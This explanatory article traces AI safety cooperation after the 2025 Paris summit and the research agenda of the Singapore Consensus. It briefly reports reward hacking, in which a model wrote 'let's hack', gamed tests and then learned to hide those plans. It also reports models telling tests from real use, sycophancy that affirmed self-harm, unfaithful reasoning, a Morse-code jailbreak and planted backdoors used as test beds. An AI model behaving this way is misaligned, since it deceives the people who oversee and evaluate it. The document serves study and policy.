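# The Singapore Consensus and other routes to AI safety cooperation after the 2025 Paris summit

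## What critics said the Paris summit left undone

The AI Action Summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and drew participants from more than 100 countries. It was the third in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The first two dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The French hosts widened the agenda to include investment, jobs, energy and public services, and many researchers who had supported the earlier summits complained that safety had been dropped. Between then and the end of 2026, scientists, companies and governments took up parts of the neglected work elsewhere. One result was the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document, revised in 2026, that lists agreed priorities for technical research on AI safety.

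A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or whether it tries to get around human control. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, even if its official name has changed, as with Britain's AI Security Institute.

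### What Bletchley and Seoul had set going

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by about 100 experts of what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. The first safety institutes date from the same period. Four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute access.

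At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work out with companies and researchers when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their examples of severe risk were a model that helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. They also planned for their safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and develop testing guidelines together, and ten such bodies formed a network later that year. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said in the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that companies would set the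 thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

The companies' half of that bargain is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers accepted at Seoul. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered undertakings, of which the first four are the most important. A company must assess a model's severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain with examples how it chose them. It must describe the safeguards that would keep risk below those thresholds. It must also say in advance what it will do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme case it undertakes not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company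 was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit showing how it had done this. The commitments have two large gaps. Companies choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and no particular body is responsible for checking whether they have kept their word.

A month after the Paris deadline, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among four companies that had joined since. In its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR named six signatories that had published nothing: the French company Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised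 its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test than publication by grading the original sixteen companies on every component of the promise. Ten fell short on at least one, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. No company scored above B-, six got an F, and the group found all the companies' risk thresholds vague. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the same tally into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had not.

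Little improved afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the twelve existing frameworks low scores on 65 weighted criteria, though they acknowledge that this may be natural for so young a field. Their more damaging finding is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, was reporting that the largest companies had weakened key pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

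### What Paris adopted, and who stayed out

France organised the summit in five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust. A month before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* still described safety as a core component. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote the paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that had helped prepare companies for the Paris deadline.

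The leaders' text, titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, is separate from the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026. The statement's signatories set priorities such as wider access to AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good jobs and environmental sustainability. They also announced a platform for public interest AI and observatories on energy use and employment. They commended the earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they did not assign anyone a frontier model safety task with a deadline.

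The copy of the summit declaration published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 states, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and neither did four other parties to the Bletchley declaration: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. The French presidency said more countries might still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

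The two best-known refusals to sign the summit statement came from Britain and the United States, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Observers speculated about other motives, including rivalry with China and objections to the statement's language on diversity. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that Washington had wanted no mention of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions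 the last two but not existential risk. A firmer passage on safety might have won over the British, but it seems unlikely to have won over Vance.

### The critics' list

The complaints that followed overlap a good deal, but they come down to five missing items.

1. Agreement on which risks need work. Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, objected that the signatories passed over dangers that France had itself acknowledged at Bletchley, namely deliberate misuse and loss of control over AI systems. The organisers had also moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a side event. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", in a remark quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. A survey of the evidence therefore existed. What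 Paris lacked was any shared decision about which of the problems in it to work on.

2. Common testing. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the columnist Parmy Olson that the summit should have turned the voluntary promises into requirements for companies to run safety tests before release and to share the results. Dennis and colleagues had asked for something milder: that the safety institutes present findings from their joint tests in Paris and commit to regular public reporting. Tegmark's version needs governments to impose a duty on companies. The institutes could manage the milder one among themselves, and the leaders' statement contains neither.

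3. Risk thresholds. For Wildeford, company promises were of limited use without clear thresholds for danger, the capacity to notice when a model meets one, and a plan for what happens then; he judged that Paris took no step towards any of these. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, had pressed the case for international thresholds before the summit. Transformer's charge that Paris ignored the subject entirely goes too far, however. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records, the British institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, held an expert session on it at the summit, with guests from aviation and nuclear power. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. Participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for frontier models, which change constantly, serve countless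 purposes and have little accident history. Many developers use capability thresholds instead, which evaluations can check, but translating a capability into a level of risk remains difficult. The session ended in open questions, and the governments' own deadline from Seoul passed without agreed proposals in the leaders' text.

4. Follow-up of company promises. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, pointed out that the official programme had no place for the companies to report on the frameworks they had promised for that very meeting. Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations in hotels around the city. Wildeford took a kinder view of the companies, since every leading developer then had some policy in place, but he noticed that France's own Mistral had none and that no one seemed to mind. That is a serious weakness in a voluntary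 system, where embarrassment is the main penalty.

5. A framework that both the United States and China accept. Transformer faulted France for failing to help negotiate agreements between the two. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, mourned the loss of a forum that had included China from the start. The signatures bear them out. Both powers signed at Bletchley, only the United States signed the ministers' statement at Seoul, and only China signed in Paris.

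Some of the summit's critics did not want all five. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement to Euronews (2025), but the first topic he wanted the next one to address was the need for democracies to keep the lead. That aim is in some tension with the fifth item, though a government could pursue a lead in capability and still agree on a few shared safeguards.

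Defenders of the summit replied that changing the subject was its achievement. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from a rhetoric of existential threats, though they also saw a missed opportunity. MacCarthy (2025) was blunter in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. An article on eTrade for all, a digital trade site, praised the turn to innovation and the public good. That turn came with funding, and Partnership on AI singled out Current AI, a new foundation with an initial $400 million for public interest projects.

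Some critics doubted that the summits could be repaired from inside. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next one, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals, because that would mix problems that are better handled separately. In his RUSI commentary, he recommended separate channels on security risks, narrow enough for Washington to accept, and suggested Singapore as a possible bridge between China and the West. Campos and Touzet proposed splitting future summits into two tracks or, failing that, founding a new forum. They cited the 1955 Geneva conference as a precedent, where governments began by sharing technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power, which opened a way to discuss nuclear risks during the Cold War.

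### Judging what came afterwards

Four questions apply to any later attempt at these tasks: who took part, how specific the text is, who must act and by when, and what happened as a result.

The Seoul commitments are a fair test case. Participation was broad, with sixteen companies at first and twenty later, though only three of them were Chinese. The text specifies what a framework must contain but not where any threshold should lie. Each company had to act by the opening of the Paris summit, and that deadline made it possible for METR and the Midas Project to count failures. Most signatories published something, but few published anything that would let an outsider hold them to it. By the same criteria, the Paris statement does well only on participation. Fifty-eight states signed it, though the absence of the United States and Britain is a large qualification, and it requires almost nothing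 of its signatories on frontier safety.

An effort makes up for Paris only if it supplies one of the five missing items. Work that governments or scientists had already planned before February 2025 is a continuation of earlier cooperation rather than a remedy for the summit's omissions. The International AI Safety Report goes back to Bletchley, and the safety institutes had their network and first joint tests under way before the Paris summit. Another edition or round of tests may be valuable without supplying anything the summit dropped. Seoul likewise cannot take credit for every framework on the list, because companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, by METR's account, eight months before that summit asked for them. Where an older programme took on a new member, a new task or a firmer deadline after Paris, only the addition could count as making up for the summit.

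## How scientists were brought to agree on a text in Singapore

Several critics of the Paris summit helped write the Singapore Consensus. Tegmark and Russell sat on the committee that drafted it, and Campos and Ó hÉigeartaigh are among its contributors. Their host, the government of Singapore, had held its first Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023. That meeting produced twelve broad questions about the future of AI. The second conference, on 26 April 2025, addressed the critics' top priority, which was to get researchers from rival countries and companies to agree on the safety problems that need work. This meeting and its successor in May 2026 are called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, or Scientific Exchange for short.

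### Drafting, meeting and redrafting

A planning committee of eight wrote a first draft before the conference met, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Three members worked at American universities (Dawn Song and Russell at Berkeley, Tegmark at MIT), two at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin), two at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal (Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj), and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (Luke Ong). The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British safety institute and NIST, the American standards agency.

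The committee sent this draft to all the participants. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April, and the drafters revised it over several rounds in response to written and in-person comments. Five coordinators managed the writing, including two officials from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean agency that promotes and regulates digital industries. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives 8 May as its publication date, twelve days after the meeting. That left little time for a major rewrite, so the committee's first draft probably determined most of the important content.

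In 2026 the organisers went through the same steps with the 2025 text as their starting point. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list a steering committee of fourteen. All eight of the original members stayed, and six people joined them:

- Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing
- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore
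- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American developers founded

The committee now had four members from American institutions and five from Chinese ones, up from three and two. More than 100 participants met again, this time from 13 countries, on 18 and 19 May. (IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* also includes 17 May.) The new edition appeared in July, which allowed more time for revision than the first edition had. It came with a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little human oversight. Concordia AI and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute ran the secretariat with IMDA, so an advocacy group now helped administer the process as well as having a seat on the committee.

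### Who took part

The contributors were mostly academics, safety staff from AI companies, people from nonprofits and officials from technical agencies. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, and Chaochao Lu, who led work on safe AI at the Shanghai AI Lab, are typical of the 111 participants listed by the conference's organisers (SCAI, 2025). *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) therefore gives the wrong impression when it reports that "leaders from 11 countries" attended the first meeting.

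The two contributor lists, including committee members and writers, differ in some revealing ways.

| Kind of participant | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| American universities | Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon | Berkeley, Harvard |
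| Chinese universities and laboratories | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing Academy of AI | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Safety institutes and offices | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, EU AI Office | Britain, Japan, South Korea, EU AI Office |

The most important change in the 2026 list is the addition of Chinese companies. In 2025 the Chinese contributors could speak about research, but none worked at a large commercial developer, whereas the American contributors included employees of nearly every leading laboratory. The 2026 list corrects much of this imbalance, although DeepSeek, probably the Chinese developer best known abroad, is on neither list.

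The other notable gap is the American federal government. The 2025 draft drew on NIST's work, but neither list includes anyone from NIST or from the American safety institute it houses. The only American public official among the 2025 contributors worked for New York City. The 2026 list does include two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry, and an official from India's IT ministry.

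### What the rules gained and cost

Singapore had its own reasons to host the conference. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), the country's digital minister said that Singapore may not make the most advanced chips or models, but could choose to contribute instead of commenting from the sidelines. Singapore had already worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and had made AI safety a focus of its digital policy talks with China in 2024. The timing also helped, because ICLR, a major machine learning conference, had brought some 8,500 people to the city. A year later, Teo gave a more commercial reason in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), arguing that Singapore cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it means to compete on trust, and that safety is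 "a vital aspect of our value proposition".

A government that talks to both powers can also take a scientific text to other governments. *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (Teo, 2025) records that, a month after the first conference, Teo chaired a closed meeting on the science of AI safety with ministers and officials from 18 countries and international organisations. But the Consensus also reflects the host's interests. Both editions open with the promise that safety research will help people "embrace AI with confidence" and give "maximal space for innovation". Someone who thinks frontier development should slow down would have explained the purpose of that research differently. Singapore also has to work to maintain its position between the powers. In September 2026 it was considering an invitation to join an AI cooperation organisation that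 China had proposed, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

The 2025 text states that contributors express views "in their individual capacities". This rule made it much easier for an OpenAI researcher or an official of the Japanese safety institute to take part, since neither needed an employer to adopt the result as policy. It also left the employers with no obligations, so nobody can tally broken promises for Singapore as METR and the Midas Project did for Seoul.

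No one had to sign the Singapore Consensus, and the published accounts of the process mention no vote, only drafts, comments and revisions. The lack of signatures meant that no government could publicly refuse to sign, which is what overshadowed the Paris statement. It also means that outsiders cannot tell who would have refused, or over which passages.

Both editions cover only technical research, not research on AI policy. That kept the meeting away from export controls, whether states should force companies to test their models, and most of what the United States and China disagree about. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient". The 2026 edition states more bluntly that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use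 them and someone holds them to account. If that is right, the most pressing problem is partly outside what the participants allowed themselves to discuss.

The boundary between research and policy has started to shift. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say the Consensus is "not a policy document", but they sort its research priorities by policy area for officials, and the companion report covers how companies manage the risks of agents in practice.

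Arguments over definitions could have taken up the whole conference, so the drafters attached a glossary and declined to defend it, writing that they "make no claims whatsoever to these being better than other alternative definitions". The glossary defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, and artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Researchers have disputed both for years. Leaving the definitions unsettled was surely worth the time it saved, but it means that two people can endorse the same sentence with different projects in mind. Alignment, for instance, is defined as making AI meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values", with a note that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. A researcher who wants to change a model's goals can support alignment research under this definition, and so can one who only wants to change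 its outputs.

### What kind of consensus this is

The drafters judged from the comments they received which points had broad agreement, so "consensus" here doesn't quite mean that everyone agreed or that nobody objected strongly enough to block the text. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the aim as demonstrating "substantial consensus" on research areas, and the text itself claims to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The published accounts give no minimum level of support that an item needed. A person's name on the list shows that they took part in the process, but not that they approved every line.

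The agreement is also limited in scope. Participants agreed that certain research would be valuable, and they did not need to agree on how likely any disaster is to do so. A scientist who thinks AI is unlikely to escape human control may still want a reliable test for it. The 2025 list includes Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, alongside employees of companies trying to build it. They can appear together because the text does not address whether to halt development.

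Agreement was easier to reach because the organisers had removed the policy questions people disagree about. Nothing in the document obliges a company to run a test or a government to pay for one. The draft also drew partly on the leading laboratories' own research agendas, so their employees had little reason to object to those priorities.

The objection applies less to the choice of risks. Unlike the Paris statement, the Singapore text covers the most extreme dangers. It has a section on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI, and its glossary includes artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. Participants from American companies and Chinese state laboratories put their names to a process that treated these as ordinary research subjects, which supplied the first thing missing from Paris, at least among scientists.

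The organisers reply that Paris had hidden an existing agreement. Tegmark told Davies that the summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He thought companies want to share their safety concerns and "they don't have to share their secret ..." to do so. On this account the narrow scope was deliberate, since rivals can cooperate on some research without losing much competitive advantage. Xue Lan called the result a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation". IMDA's representatives describe the Consensus in *Strengthening global AI Safety* as a living document and the beginning of a wider dialogue.

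Tegmark is persuasive when he says that researchers share a consensus on safety. He also said that governments and technology companies share it, but the conference could not establish that, because its contributors spoke for themselves and included no U.S. federal officials. In Paris, governments disagreed about what they should do and say, and an agreement among scientists about what to study does not resolve that disagreement. The claim that 2025 was only a beginning has held up better, since a group of large Chinese companies absent from the first edition joined the second.

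### The report on the evidence and the list of research

The Singapore Consensus relies heavily on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of what researchers know, and lists what they should find out next. The report's first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), recommended no policies and acknowledged that its experts still disagreed on several points, some of them major. The 2026 edition of the Consensus describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the report.

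The report presents findings, and the Singapore text turns them into research tasks. For example, in the report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The Singapore text of July 2026 therefore calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

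The two documents should not count as independent confirmation of each other, because many of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs the report and sits on the Singapore committee. Sören Mindermann was the scientific lead of the report's first edition and helped coordinate the writing of both Singapore texts. Stephen Casper has written for two editions of the report and both Singapore texts. Russell, Song, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the report in 2025.

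After the Paris summit, the report's writers found a yearly cycle too slow and published interim updates on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the AI summit in India. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier and drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio explained the narrower scope partly as a way to complement a new United Nations scientific panel. The 40-member panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

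The two Singapore texts give different numbers of governments backing the report, mostly because they count differently. The 2025 edition describes it as "backed by 33 governments", the 2026 edition as "backed by 29 national governments". In 2025, 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, which makes 33 only if the three international organisations count as governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries and the same three organisations made nominations in 2026, which would be 32 by the old method.

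The United States is the only country that dropped out. Its nominee in 2025 was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries on the panel in their October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and again in their November update (2025). Bengio confirmed in February that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The reason remains unclear.

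Government backing for the report was limited. The panel gave only technical feedback, the independent writers had full control of the content, and both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported them. When the United States withdrew, the report therefore lost a nominee and some political weight but kept American expertise. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT still helped to write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The Chinese government kept its place on the panel, but Zhipu, the only Chinese company to review the first edition, is not among the reviewers of the second.

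## What the Singapore Consensus asks researchers to work on

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus sorts technical safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of an AI system, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling those systems once they are in use. It calls this arrangement defence in depth, an engineering term for stacking several protections so that one failure does not lead to disaster. For example, monitoring for misuse might catch someone exploiting a dangerous ability that the developer missed in testing. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons, because three layers protect people hardly better than one if the same trick gets past the testing, the training and the monitoring.

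### Assessing risk

Assessing a risk means estimating how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The main difficulty is that testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit on the worst the model might do. Song and colleagues give the example of a system that reliably provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add a case that affected far more people. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so eager to agree with users that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm.

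An uplift study is one way to measure something closer to real harm. Researchers compare people who have access to an AI system with people who do not, to see how much the system helps with a task such as planning a biological attack. A quiz on a model's knowledge of biology cannot show whether a novice could use that knowledge. Because researchers cannot let anyone carry out a real attack, they have to choose a substitute task and argue that it is similar enough.

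The Singapore Consensus also calls for better measurement in general. A test can reward skill at taking tests, predict little about behaviour in ordinary use, or fail to measure what it is named after, such as deception. Song and colleagues point out that imprecise tests force developers to keep large safety margins, which more precise tests would let them reduce. A company impatient to release its models therefore also has a reason to want better tests.

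Giving outside auditors the access they need could expose a company's secrets. The ideal in both editions is a double-blind audit, in which the auditor never sees the model's parameters directly and the company never learns exactly which tests the auditor ran. Researchers know such audits are possible, but they still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs, and someone has to build the software.

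The Singapore Consensus calls for risk thresholds that trigger a specified action, because assessment is useful only if the results change what people do. The 2025 edition lists thresholds among the open problems in testing and suggests, as its one example, that a system that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks might count as an unacceptable risk. The 2026 edition gives thresholds more prominence, putting agreed thresholds first in a list of research directions that matter in every policy area. Its chapter on control also calls for red lines on loss of control, meaning behaviours that developers must rule out altogether, defined precisely enough for someone to check. Neither edition proposes where any threshold should lie.

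This meets only part of what the critics of Paris wanted. Researchers can find out which test results correlate with which dangers, but governments, companies and the public should decide how much danger is acceptable. Companies can also move a threshold, however precise it is. Miailhe (2026), in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, wrote that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds and then shifted them as competition grew. Miailhe contributed to the 2026 edition, which mentions only that "some AI companies" revised their safety frameworks after models crossed a threshold or new regulations took effect.

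### Specifying, building and verifying

Research on development follows three steps from traditional safety engineering. Developers specify how a system should behave, build it, and verify that it behaves that way. They also need to validate the specification, since a system can meet it exactly and still not be what anyone wanted.

A well-known failure of specification is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training without doing the intended job. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning while working on programming problems, and produced answers that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to conceal them. One research task is therefore to search a specification for loopholes early on, much as companies hire people to attack their finished products. Another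 is to handle people's disagreements about how AI should behave. The Singapore Consensus says these disagreements are unlikely to go away, and suggests adapting procedures that people already accept, such as voting.

At the building stage, much of the research is about safeguards that withstand attacks. Developers already train models on inputs that testers design to make them fail. This makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Zou and colleagues, whom the 2026 edition cites, collected over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in a public competition. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are even harder to protect because users can retrain them. When the 2025 edition appeared, a few dozen steps of retraining on harmful data could often undo the best available protections.

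Developers could also avoid giving a system dangerous abilities. The Singapore Consensus separates three traits: how independently a system acts, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and how well it performs them. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, performs one narrow task very well but does not act independently. A robotic lawnmower acts independently but can do little else. Both are easy to control, but control becomes seriously difficult when one system has all three traits. Researchers could look for ways to leave out whichever trait a job does not need. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting systems are not always reliable or competitive with ordinary ones.

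Verification methods range from mathematical proof to looking inside a model. A formal proof gives certainty if its assumptions hold, but both editions of the Consensus say that current methods could not provide strong guarantees about how a frontier model behaves. A more modest aim is to prove properties of the code an AI system writes or the software that confines it. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model represents ideas internally. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but that reasoning can be misleading. Models have given a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint, such as the correct option in a quiz always being B.

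Researchers can test these methods by planting a flaw in a model, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, and checking whether each method detects it. Song and colleagues compare such models to laboratory mice in which scientists induce a disease to test treatments.

### Controlling systems in use

The Singapore Consensus uses "control" to mean monitoring a system after its creation and stepping in where necessary. A company can scan users' questions, the model's reasoning and its answers. Identifying dangerous users is hard because some people who ask alarming questions are testing the system for good reasons, while determined abusers try to disguise what they are doing. Switching a system off can also be difficult if it runs on many machines at once or is driving a car. Other researchers are working on chips that could report what is running on them. If these worked, countries could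 check whether others were keeping an agreement on AI.

The hardest problem in this area is overseeing systems that are more capable than their overseers. One idea is to give people weaker but more trusted AI assistants, and another is to have capable systems argue against each other before a judge. Song and colleagues warn that these methods might not work for superhuman systems. They also cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If it applies here, people can supervise only so much, however good their assistants are. A more practical research task is to estimate how likely a given combination of oversight methods is to succeed, so that developers have a figure to debate.

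### Where a bioweapons filter belongs

The three areas overlap. The 2025 edition gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Adding the filter counts as control if "the system" means only the language model, and as development if the system also includes the filter.

The diagram's caption, however, gets the area numbers wrong. It puts the filter in Area 2 if the system is the model alone, and in Area 1 if the system includes the filter. The document numbers risk assessment as Area 1, development as Area 2 and control as Area 3, so the filter belongs in Area 3 in the first case and Area 2 in the second. The error seems to be a slip, since the caption introduces the filter as an example of the overlap between Areas 2 and 3.

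The rest of the document leaves unclear which category the filter belongs to. The glossary lists content filters as possible components of an AI system, which would make this one part of development, but the chapter on control treats a filter on a chatbot's answers as an example of monitoring.

Who runs the filter usually matters more than which heading it falls under, since someone has to build it either way. A company that offers a model only through its own service can keep the filter switched on, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out, so only protections inside the model have a chance of surviving its release. The filter also needs its own assessment to find out how many dangerous questions it lets through and how many ordinary biology questions it blocks.

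### What changed in 2026

The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area. It covers how companies, governments and the public can prepare for AI failures and misuse, limit the damage and recover. In the 2025 edition, the subject took up one paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. Bengio and colleagues gave it its own area because incidents had increased, which they said made it clear that prevention alone was not enough.

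Part of this change is relabelling. Watermarks for AI-generated content, tools for tracing where a model came from and ways of tracking computer chips moved from control. But the new chapter also adds material on the institutions that agents will need when they trade or make agreements with one another, and on what companies do with their best models before release. Developers use these models internally to build new models and check their safety, and outsiders know little about this use. The Singapore Consensus asks for measurements as basic as how research effort divides between people and AI.

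The rest of the text gives more weight to three problems, the first of which is misuse. By July 2026, AI models had outperformed experts with doctorates on some tests related to biological and chemical weapons, and new models had raised the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Several developers reported that they could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The text describes a major biological attack with the help of AI as possible "within months or years".

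The Singapore Consensus now has a section on open-weight models. It puts them three to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability, so people will soon be able to use the abilities of today's closed models without a company monitoring them. Researchers have made some progress on protecting open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as did the usual methods, which developers apply after the main training. Methods that try to make a trained model forget something have done less well. The best withstood several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is better than a few dozen but would not much hinder a determined user.

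The Singapore Consensus also gives more space to models that can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that its good behaviour in tests was not reliable evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers can remove the clues that give a test away, or watch for suspicious behaviour during the test, but nobody knows how well these methods will work on future models. The problem weakens several safeguards at once, because developers also use tests to decide whether their training and monitoring work.

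A new note for officials sorts the research into seven policy areas:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control, including the oversight of AI development that companies have automated

Each entry describes what is at stake and lists research directions, with references to the main text. One proposal, for officials worried about chatbots and mental health, is to run trials that start small and expand gradually, as in medicine. The entry on child safety is unusual because it describes the science as already fairly mature. The obstacles are that companies have not adopted common standards and that people can easily remove the safeguards from some systems.

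### Following cyber misuse through the four areas

Cyber misuse shows how the areas are supposed to work together. Assessment begins with a threat model, which describes who might use AI to attack what, and how. Researchers then need harder tests, because a test that every new model does well on cannot distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Some developers say their current tests cannot rule out that a model could run an attack from start to finish, or find and exploit serious weaknesses in software.

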